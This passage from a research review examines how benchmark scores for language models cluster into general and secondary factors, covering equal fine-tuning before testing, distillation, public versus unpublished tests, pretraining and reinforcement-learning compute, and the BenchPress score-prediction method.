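Targeted training can change a benchmark's loading as well as its intercept. Before any extra training, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU unless they had been pretrained with at least about 10²² operations. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat guessing at about a twentieth of that compute, and compute accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 63 per cent. Among the smaller models, MMLU's loading was close to zero before the extra training because they all scored about the same, however capable they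 were. Once they had learned how to answer the questions, their scores reflected their differences in capability.

### Equal training on 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to a full score matrix of 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used models of up to 14 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and benchmarks that came with their own training questions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, and tested each copy on questions it had not trained on.

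Kendall's tau compares two benchmarks' rankings by taking the share of model pairs that they put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the models received equal training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on the order of about 88 per cent of model pairs on average, up from 76. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without listing options, had been an outlier, but its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

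The principal components changed too:

| Share of variance | Ordinary testing | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| First component, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component, all 61 models | 13% | 7% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Second component, Qwen models only | 9% | 2% |

If the analysis used standardised scores, the second eigenvalue for all 61 models fell from about 3.1 under ordinary testing to about 1.7 after equal training. Random scores for 61 models on 24 benchmarks give a second eigenvalue of about 2.2, so parallel analysis would keep the second component under ordinary testing and reject it after equal training. However, this version of parallel analysis often misses small factors.

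Part of the second dimension in ordinary scores is therefore probably task preparation. The general factor looks stronger once every model has had the same practice. It could also weaken over time if developers began preparing their models for different tests, because the correlations between benchmarks would fall even if the underlying abilities were as closely related as before.

Zhang and colleagues have good evidence against the idea that the fine-tuning itself made the models more alike. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among base models, that ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (a tau of 0.78), so the order was largely there beforehand. Among instruction-tuned models, which are worse at predicting ordinary text, tau was only 0.51.

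Equal training may bring rankings together less in other settings than it did in this study. The researchers dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and equal training is least likely to bring rankings together on those benchmarks. Some of the rise in agreement may also come from less noise, since small models that can only guess at a task are ranked in nearly random order. Equal training can also hide a real advantage. If one model is already good at mathematics and the others then learn the same skill, its lead shrinks, even though that lead was useful to anyone who needed the model as it was.

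The result also may not apply to the strongest models, because none of the 61 was a reasoning model and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) does cover such models. It uses public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks to build BenchPress, which predicts missing scores from two dimensions. The second dimension might reflect preparation, a separate ability or a mixture of both. Giving the models equal training could help distinguish these possibilities, but some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

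### From copied style to distilled reasoning

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, many developers fine-tuned open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that these models learned ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but fell short of it in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. People who compared the answers had trouble noticing these weaknesses. A score matrix built mainly from human ratings would therefore have overstated the models' abilities, while one that included coding and factual tests would have shown the weaknesses.

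Distillation has changed a lot since then. The student now often learns from a reasoning model's full working instead of short chat answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's predictions for each word. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), developers use distillation to compress large models, merge several specialists into one model, and let a model learn from a better version of itself.

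Some of these students improve well outside the subject they trained on. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small mathematics specialist to teach a larger model, using only mathematics problems, then tested the larger model on GPQA Diamond and on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

| | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFBench (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Small specialist (teacher) | 51.8 | 26.0 |
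| Student before distillation | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| Student after ordinary on-policy distillation | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Student after the paper's own method | 56.5 | 27.0 |

With both methods, the student became better at science than its teacher, so it did more than copy the teacher's answers. But the improvement was narrow. The paper's own method raised science by 0.7 in log-odds and instructions by almost nothing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had much the same effect in Huan's experiment, so this pattern may depend more on what mathematics practice teaches than on the training method.

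*SimOPD* (2026) also reports that students trained on mathematics problems improved on ARC's school science questions, GPQA and a test covering many subjects. But the starting model scored only 14.1 per cent on GPQA, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. The science result in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* is more convincing because that student started well above chance.

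Other studies found that gains in mathematics can come with weaker results on general tasks. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared student models that learned long reasoning with student models that learned short answers, using the same questions for both. With a general set of questions, a reasoning student with three billion parameters scored 55.4 on open-ended mathematics, while a short-answer student with 14 billion scored 53.7. When the questions were mostly mathematics, the small reasoning students did even better at mathematics but fell well behind on general tasks. The gap had only partly closed at 14 billion parameters.

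Students trained on short answers to the same mathematics-heavy questions had no such problem with general tasks, so the damage came from the long reasoning format rather than the subject. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a reasoning model's solutions changes a model's wording even in tasks unrelated to mathematics.

*EKLAV* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a narrower task, ranking tables by relevance. Student models that learned to copy the teacher's full reasoning beat those that learned only the final answers on every benchmark similar to the training data. The answer-only students did better on three of the four benchmarks that were unlike the training data. An evaluator who had only the similar benchmarks would have picked the method that did worse on most of the others.

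### Public and unpublished tests

Distillation has also become a political issue. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A White House memo quoted by Defense One (2026) says that models built this way don't match the original's full performance but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If so, these models' scores should drop on tests their developers couldn't prepare for.

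The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tests models on software benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes. The figures below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), except those for GPT-5.4 mini, which come from CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026).

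| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 73 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on PortBench, which is unpublished. This would look like strong evidence of leaks, task preparation or imitation if OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini did not have almost the same two scores as GLM-5.2. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than the public test does, which in the factor equation means a higher loading. Or GPT-5.4 mini may be a distilled model too, since Anthropic says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

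A higher loading can't explain why Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test but trails it by 17 on PortBench. The public test involves fixing reported bugs in existing projects, while PortBench involves rewriting whole programs, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in skill.

Selective reporting can also make a model look stronger, even if its developer did nothing to prepare it for particular benchmarks. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as leading US models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to feature.

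There is also at least one counterexample to the White House's claim. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post on a security blog, describes an unpublished test of whether models can find and exploit known security flaws. GLM 5.1, which some people allege was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better on it than Opus 4.6. The test has only ten scenarios, all in cybersecurity, so it is weak evidence about broad ability.

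### Telling preparation from ability

Targeted training can also teach real skills. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it with altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the conditions, and the organisers didn't ban the practice. A model that has practised thousands of programming tasks may likewise have become better at programming, but it hasn't necessarily improved at everything else that usually goes with a high programming score.

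Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark during pretraining, well before anyone writes practice questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, so a developer can keep the closest tenth of the text for pretraining. If this adds more science text, it may well increase the model's knowledge of science. But if the developer chose the text to match certain tests, scores on those tests will probably improve more than scores on other tests of the same subject.

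Researchers can narrow down the cause of a model's lead by changing one thing at a time. If the lead disappears on new questions of the same kind, the likely cause is that test questions leaked into the training data. If it remains on new questions but disappears in another format, the model had learned the format. A lead that remains in both cases could still reflect a narrow skill, so researchers also need to test quite different tasks. Giving all the models the same training also shows whether the others can quickly catch up.

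In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) applied equal training to reasoning models. They first fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. For reasoning tasks, giving every model the same training may therefore favour those that suit the chosen data.

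Their method uses little outside data. A model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the most frequent answer to each question, without using the correct answers. This training can make the model more consistent, but it doesn't show the model how to solve a problem. To check for overfitting, the researchers trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

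Wang and Heckel compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After all the models went through the new procedure, that lead almost vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, kept a consistent advantage.

This is good evidence that distillation gave the model something that brief practice couldn't. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) suggests what that might be. Distilled models considered a problem from several angles and commented on their own progress more often than base models or models that had only had reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker because it relies partly on counting words in the models' answers, and the imitation models of 2023 had shown that a model can easily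 copy a style without the skill behind it.

The vanished 27-point lead is harder to interpret. The procedure includes reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, which developers had also used to make several of the fine-tuned models. The base model may have caught up because it had received much the same training, rather than because the earlier gains weren't real. Even if those gains came mainly from using existing skills more reliably, they mattered to anyone who used the models without further training.

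Wang and Heckel compared these models only on mathematics tests, so the remaining advantage of DeepSeek-R1-Distill could reflect better mathematics without any broader improvement. Researchers could check this by giving distilled and undistilled versions of one base model the same training, then testing both on unpublished tasks in several unrelated subjects. They could do this now with models whose weights anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2.

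## Do pretraining and post-training compute drive different dimensions?

Pretraining compute raises scores on nearly every benchmark, whereas reinforcement learning compute mainly raises scores on mathematics, programming and whatever else the training covers. This partly fits the idea that each kind of compute drives its own dimension. However, better-pretrained models gain more from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at length, and developers can also raise mathematics and programming scores during pretraining.

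In its simplest form, the hypothesis says that a benchmark score depends on two amounts of compute:

log-odds of score = intercept + a × log(pretraining compute) + b × log(later compute)

Later compute covers post-training and the compute a model uses while answering. If the hypothesis is right, a is positive for every benchmark, while b is large for mathematics and programming and close to zero for others, such as factual recall. A new training paradigm would then change the balance between the two kinds of compute but leave a and b unchanged, so old equations would still work given both amounts.

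### From pretraining compute to a new task

The best evidence on pretraining comes from Ruan and colleagues, whose 77 base models belong to 21 families. A family, such as Llama 2, is a set of models that share a recipe but differ in size. The researchers estimated the compute behind each model with a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

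Their three components link compute to scores in two steps. Within a family, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

component = family slope × log(compute) + family starting level

The components then predict performance on a new task:

log-odds of success = weight₁ × component₁ + weight₂ × component₂ + weight₃ × component₃ + constant

The weights are the same for all families. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into component values, so one equation can cover models with very different recipes.

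Within each model family, compute accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the general component. Compute is less closely related to the mathematics-and-programming and programming components, which would make sense if those two depended more on the choice of training data than on the amount of compute.

GSM8K, the school mathematics test, shows how a prediction works. Ruan's team left it out of the components and fitted the equation to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B. Because each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the equation also has a version that uses the scores directly. Here it is for Llama 2 70B, which was not among the 47, when the model writes out its working:

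| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.698 | 5.03 | 3.51 |
| ARC | 0.673 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag | 0.873 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Winogrande | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.449 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd (common sense in several languages) | 0.825 | −2.39 | −1.97 |
| HumanEval | 0.299 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
| Constant | | | −4.77 |
| Total, before rounding | | | 0.42 |

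Log-odds of 0.42 correspond to a score of 60 per cent. A version based on compute alone gives 2.04 × log₁₀(840) − 5.53 = 0.44, or 61 per cent, where 840 is the model's compute in units of 10²¹ operations. This close agreement is expected because the researchers used the Llama 2 family to calibrate the compute scale.

### The same compute spent on different data

Compute alone is a poor guide when comparing models from different families. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, used less than 3 per cent of Llama 2 70B's compute, yet the same equation predicts that it would score 69 per cent on GSM8K. A Llama 2 model would need about 56 times Phi-2's compute to reach that predicted score. Part of Phi-2's advantage comes from an oddity in the equation, which gives XWinograd a negative weight, so Phi-2's poor score on that benchmark raises the prediction. With Llama 2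 70B's XWinograd score, Phi-2's predicted GSM8K score would be 52 per cent. Ruan and colleagues also note that their compute figure for Phi excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic data.

Code Llama shows more directly that the content of pretraining matters. Meta made it by continuing to train Llama 2, mostly on code.

| Base model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
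|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 43.8 | 77.7 | 12.8 |
| Code Llama 7B | 106 | 31.1 | 60.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 840 | 69.8 | 87.3 | 29.9 |
| Code Llama 70B | 1,268 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 54.9 |

The additional pretraining compute raised programming scores by more than 20 points at both sizes and lowered the other two. Pretraining alone can therefore produce a dimension that contrasts programming with general knowledge, so such a dimension in newer models needn't come from reinforcement learning.

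Ruan's study can't test the hypothesis about post-training, because its main analysis uses only base models. The researchers did use tuned models to predict scores on tests of AI agents, and an equation fitted to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's scores. But they had no compute figures for GPT-4 or Claude, and for open models they counted only pretraining data, reasoning that tuning data were usually a small fraction of the total and hard to estimate. That was reasonable for 2023 models, but it would leave out much more of the training compute for a model with a long run of reinforcement learning.

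### Letting skills grow at different rates

A large model trained briefly and a small model trained for a long time can use the same compute, but they may not have the same strengths. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, therefore entered size and training tokens separately:

skill = family intercept + a × log(size) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(size) × log(tokens)

Each skill has its own a, b and c, shared by all families. The skills determine benchmark scores through loadings, as in factor analysis. The data cover 30 families and the 12 benchmarks from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

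With three skills, the results partly support the hypothesis. Reasoning, which includes mathematics and the harder knowledge tests, depended mainly on size and only slightly on tokens. Knowledge, here meaning ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, depended strongly on both. Instruction following rose sharply with instruction tuning, which affected it much more than size or tokens did. Hardy and colleagues similarly linked size mainly to the general factor and the chat template to the IFEval factor.

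Some of these findings depend on the number of skills. With two skills, instruction following merges with other abilities, and with four, its relationship to size and tokens changes. The effect of tuning on reasoning is unclear. One figure caption describes it as moderately negative, but the main text reports no clear rule.

The family intercept is a problem for the hypothesis because, as Maia Polo and colleagues explain, it includes everything particular to a family, such as data quality and post-training. If a new family has an unusually high reasoning intercept, the cause could be reinforcement learning or better mathematical text in pretraining. The researchers treated base and tuned versions as separate families, which helps isolate the effect of tuning. But because all families share the same slopes, the equation assumes that tuning adds as much to a skill in small models as in large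 ones.

Kearns tested whether the general factor is largely a proxy for model size by adding parameter count to factor analysis. Kearns fitted this "structured capabilities model" to the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the subtasks shared. In Kearns's structured model, which added a size term and converted the scores to a logistic scale, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. The size term probably did not cause this split, because a model with the conversion but no size term gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent.

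The structured model's advantage in prediction is uncertain too. Its average squared error on left-out subtasks was 1.16, against 1.47 for Ruan's component method, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single subtask.

A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained. The rest could come from training tokens, data quality or post-training, which the analysis doesn't include.

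### What reinforcement-learning compute buys

For reinforcement learning, researchers can measure the effect of compute within a single training run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on such runs. They tested models on held-out mathematics problems similar to the training problems, and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

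score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

At the midpoint, the model has made half of its eventual gain. Their estimate of the steepness for their own recipe is close to 2. At a steepness of 2, the model has made 10 per cent of the gain at a third of the midpoint compute and 90 per cent at three times the midpoint compute, so most of the improvement comes within a ninefold increase. By contrast, Ruan's general component kept rising over about five orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

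The curves predicted longer runs well when the recipe stayed the same. For a model with eight billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. When the researchers trained a model on mathematics and programming together, scores in both rose along similar curves.

But the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning were not independent. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the eight-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, and it had a much higher ceiling. The hypothesis's equation therefore needs an extra term that multiplies the two kinds of compute together.

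The reinforcement-learning recipe also matters a lot. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of reinforcement-learning compute and get quite different benchmark gains.

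Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked at more subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well, but programming and planning scores less reliably.

They also gave Gemma-3-12B-IT the same mathematics training. Its mathematics scores rose, as Qwen's had, but the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma model had already had instruction tuning and the Qwen model had not. Still, the result is a problem for the hypothesis, which treats b as a fixed property of each benchmark. If b can be positive for one starting model and negative for another, a forecaster can't predict which way a score will move from reinforcement-learning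 compute alone.

Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model can usually approach a problem in several ways, and reinforcement learning makes it use the ones that worked in training more often. It also uses them more on problems it treats as similar, where they may or may not work. In a sample of 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 approaches per question before this training and 2.66 after. Another language model helped to identify the approaches, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

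There are few figures for how much compute developers use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Without the starting amounts, we can't calculate reinforcement learning's share of either company's training compute. But if a developer started at R1-Zero's level and increased it tenfold with the same pretraining, reinforcement learning would make up 27 per cent of all training compute, which an estimate based only on pretraining would miss.

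### Compute spent on answering

Models can also use more compute when they answer, by writing out their reasoning or trying several times. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate equations for base models' GSM8K scores when the models answered directly, when they wrote out their working, and when they did so five times and took the most common answer. The table gives each equation's predictions for two Llama 2 models and its weights on the three components.

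| How the model answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | General | Maths and programming | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 6% | 17% | 2.69 | 1.55 | −0.36 |
| With written working | 16% | 60% | 2.56 | 4.64 | 4.21 |
| Most common of five answers | 17% | 66% | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.95 |

Prompting the models to write out their working raises the benchmark score by 1.1 in log-odds for the small model and 2.0 for the large one, so the benefit grows with pretraining. It also triples the benchmark's loading on the mathematics and programming component, while the loading on the general component hardly changes. These base models had no post-training, so a different prompting method alone can change a benchmark's loadings.

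On BIG-Bench Hard, by contrast, written working raised the weight on the general component more (from 2.70 to 4.20) than the weight on mathematics and programming (from 3.06 to 3.81). In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning helped far more with mathematics than with vision. Compute at answering time therefore seems to help on many tasks that need several steps, but much less where the difficulty is seeing or knowing something.

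How much a model gains from repeated attempts is fairly predictable from its existing skills. Maia Polo and colleagues used seven models to estimate how the chance of solving each problem in the MATH benchmark depends on the three skills. They then accurately predicted how three larger models' success rates would rise with the number of attempts. This suggests that repeated sampling mostly relies on skills that ordinary scores reflect.

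### Why the two are hard to separate

Even if a researcher obtained both compute figures for every leading model, the two would probably correlate strongly, because both have grown over time. If the correlation were 0.95, the margins of error for a and b would be about 3.2 times as wide as with uncorrelated figures, and the researcher would need about ten times as many models for the same precision. If the two were perfectly correlated, the score matrix could have a single factor even though two separate causes produced it.

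Each principal component wouldn't match a single kind of compute even if pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute were uncorrelated. Suppose knowledge scores depend only on pretraining, and mathematics scores depend equally on pretraining and reinforcement learning. The first component would then correlate at 0.92 with pretraining compute and at 0.38 with reinforcement-learning compute. An analyst who labelled it "pretraining" would be roughly right, but would credit pretraining with some of the gains from reinforcement learning.

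Developers of the strongest models publish few compute figures, and those they do publish may omit compute that matters. Other models generated some of Phi's training text, and a student model distilled from a reasoning model benefits from reinforcement learning that the student's developer never ran. Counting only the student's own post-training compute would greatly understate the compute behind its mathematics scores.

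Pretraining can also include task preparation. If it includes thousands of worked mathematics problems, some of the benefit people associate with post-training will be attributed to pretraining. Code Llama's scores suggest that this effect could be large. It may therefore be a mistake to divide training by stage, as the hypothesis does, because the material a model practises on may matter more than when it practises.

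### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test would set both kinds of compute deliberately instead of relying on developers' choices. Researchers could pretrain six base models on the same mixture of text, in three sizes and with two amounts of data for each size. Varying both size and data is important because reasoning depended much more on size than on tokens in *Sloth*. They would then give two copies of each model the same reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and the other on a distant subject such as law, and test them at regular intervals. Every test would use the same limit on reasoning length and include unpublished benchmarks in subjects outside the training.

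Pretraining for another set of base models would include the mathematics problems and their solutions. If these models had the same score profile as the models trained on the problems with reinforcement learning, the content would matter more than the training stage.

A well-funded group could afford the reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for each of their medium-sized runs. Twelve runs of that length would take 192,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what their study used, although pretraining the base models would take additional compute. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jingyan Shen and others that already relates the returns from reinforcement learning to pretraining, which is part of what this experiment would measure.

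For each benchmark, the researchers would estimate the effect of pretraining, the effect of reinforcement learning and the extra effect of combining them. If the two drove separate dimensions, reinforcement learning would produce much the same pattern of gains across benchmarks whether the training subject was mathematics or law, and at every level of pretraining. If training on a subject mainly raised scores in that subject, each kind of training would have its own effect and there would be no general post-training dimension. If the extra effect of combining them was large, as the results so far suggest, a forecaster would need to know how much pretraining a model had before predicting what reinforcement learning would add.

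## How well do factors from older models predict newer ones?

Factors estimated on older models usually predict a new model's benchmark scores to within five or six points out of 100, provided that about five of the new model's scores are already known and the older models include similar ones. Predictions were worse for the first reasoning models, which had few similar predecessors.

In a fair test, the analyst estimates everything from models released before the one being predicted. Krakauer described how strong the general factor was in each of four periods but didn't use one period to predict the next. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, but only on tests of AI agents. BenchPress has been tested more broadly, on many target models and over a hundred benchmarks.

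### The matrix behind BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. Whenever a source compared a model with its competitors, they looked up the competitors' documents too. They ended up with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score.

They then kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark, because near-duplicates would have made prediction too easy. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. The final matrix has 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3 per cent of the cells. At least 51 of the models are reasoning models.

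Rerunning the same test can change a model's benchmark score by one to three points, and using different testing software can change it by more than five. No method could therefore predict scores perfectly, even with full knowledge of each model's abilities.

### Are there really two dimensions?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give evidence that two components are enough. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them using one component, then two, then more. The error was lowest with two. Adding more made the predictions worse, presumably because the extra components fitted noise.

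They also looked at blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, the first component held 90 per cent of the variance and the first two held 98 per cent. In another block, of six models and 13 benchmarks, two components held 96 per cent. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because with so few models, two components would hold about two-thirds of the variance even if the scores were random.

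The first component is a general factor on which all 133 benchmarks load with the same sign. The second has coding and long documents at one end, and web search and competition mathematics at the other. It may partly separate older tests from newer ones, since two of the five benchmarks nearest the mathematics end are competitions held in 2026. Few older models have scores on these competitions, so most of the values used for that part of the component were filled in rather than measured.

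The researchers also tested whether two components still work best for new models. They removed the newest 17 models from the matrix, then predicted the rest of each one's scores from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Two components still gave the lowest error on a logistic scale, but with raw percentages, one, two and three components did about equally well.

This suggests that the number of dimensions is stable, but it is weak evidence about whether the arrival of reasoning models changed the factors. All 17 models are reasoning models, nearly all from 2026, but the older part of the matrix already contained dozens of other reasoning models. Two components could also remain the best number even if the loadings on them had changed.

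### How BenchPress fills a gap

BenchPress predicts a missing score in four steps:

1. It converts percentages to log-odds and leaves other scales, such as chess-style ratings, as they are.
2. It standardises each benchmark, using the average and spread of the scores available.
3. It fits an equation to the known scores and uses it to predict the missing ones.
4. It converts the predictions back to the benchmark's original scale.

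After standardisation, the equation in the third step amounts to:

standardised score = model's average + a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂

The model's average is the mean of its known standardised scores. Each model has two *a* values, and each benchmark has two *b* values. The program fits these by alternately solving for one set while holding the other fixed, with a penalty on large values. It repeats this from ten random starting points and averages the results. Each model therefore has three fitted numbers, its average and its two *a* values, but the researchers call the method two-dimensional because only the last two terms form the low-rank correction.

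Suppose that older models' log-odds on a benchmark average 0.4 (a score of 60 per cent), with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the equation puts a new model one standard deviation above average, its predicted log-odds are 1.6, or 83 per cent. The older models' average serves as the intercept, and their standard deviation is part of the loading. Both could be wrong for a model trained in a new way.

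With a single seed score, the equation can't distinguish a strong model from a specialised one. The model's average is that score, which leaves nothing for the two *a* values to explain, so BenchPress predicts that the model is equally far above average on every benchmark. More seed scores can reveal that a model is better at mathematics than at reading. But BenchPress can use that information well only if the older models differed from one another in a similar way, because the *b* values come mostly from them.

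Zeng and Papailiopoulos first tested the method without considering when models were released. They hid a random half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. Some errors were much larger, so a prediction interval had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90 per cent of the time.

### Predicting 27 models from their predecessors

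In the time-ordered test, BenchPress predicted each target model's scores using only scores from models released before it, plus one, five or ten randomly chosen scores from the target itself. The 27 targets ranged from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November, and each had more than 20 known scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score from the target, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

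These figures understate the method's error, because the researchers counted each seed score as a prediction with zero error. For example, Grok 3 Beta has 21 known scores, so with ten seeds, ten of its 21 errors are zero by definition. Its median error of 0.5 points is therefore the smallest error among the 11 scores that BenchPress had to predict.

The median number of known scores among the 27 targets is 34. For a target with that many, the reported median error with ten seeds is about the 30th percentile of the errors on unseen scores. If those errors follow a bell curve, their median would be roughly 9.5 points with one seed, 6 with five and 4.5 with ten. More seeds still help, but much less than in the published figures. The seeds matter least for the three targets with more than 60 known scores, which had errors of 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points with ten seeds.

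This test bears on the shift to reasoning models because BenchPress had to predict DeepSeek-R1 from 23 older models, nearly all of them non-reasoning. Its errors were 12.0, 7.2 and 3.7 points with one, five and ten seeds, all above the median for the 27 targets. The table groups the published results by model type and date and averages the models' errors in each group. It shows that R1 was not an isolated case.

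| Target models | Number | Error with one seed | Error with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, January to April 2025 | 6 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning, January to April 2025 | 6 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Non-reasoning, May 2025 onwards | 2 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Reasoning, May 2025 onwards | 13 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

In the first four months, the reasoning models were clearly harder to predict than the non-reasoning models. With five seeds, if we pair each of the six reasoning models with each of the six non-reasoning models, the reasoning model has the larger error in 35 of the 36 pairs. Both groups had similar numbers of older models to draw on and known scores, so neither explains the gap.

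From May onwards, the error for reasoning models fell to about what it had been for non-reasoning models. By then the matrix contained more reasoning models, but it had also grown overall, which would have helped on its own. Reasoning models don't seem inherently hard to predict. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random across the whole matrix, where reasoning models are the majority, reasoning models' scores were easier to predict than the others.

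The early gap is consistent with a change in intercepts or loadings but doesn't prove one. Developers of reasoning models tend to report results on hard mathematics and programming tests. Scores on these tests vary widely, and the researchers found that such benchmarks are harder to predict for any model. The published errors don't show direction, so we can't tell whether BenchPress predicted mathematics scores that were too low and knowledge scores that were too high, as a shift in intercepts would imply. The matrix is public, so someone could check this fairly easily.

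BenchPress also needs some older results on a benchmark to predict new scores on it. The researchers dropped scores for which the older data allowed no prediction, so their prediction errors don't cover benchmarks that had only just appeared.

### Does it matter how recent the older models are?

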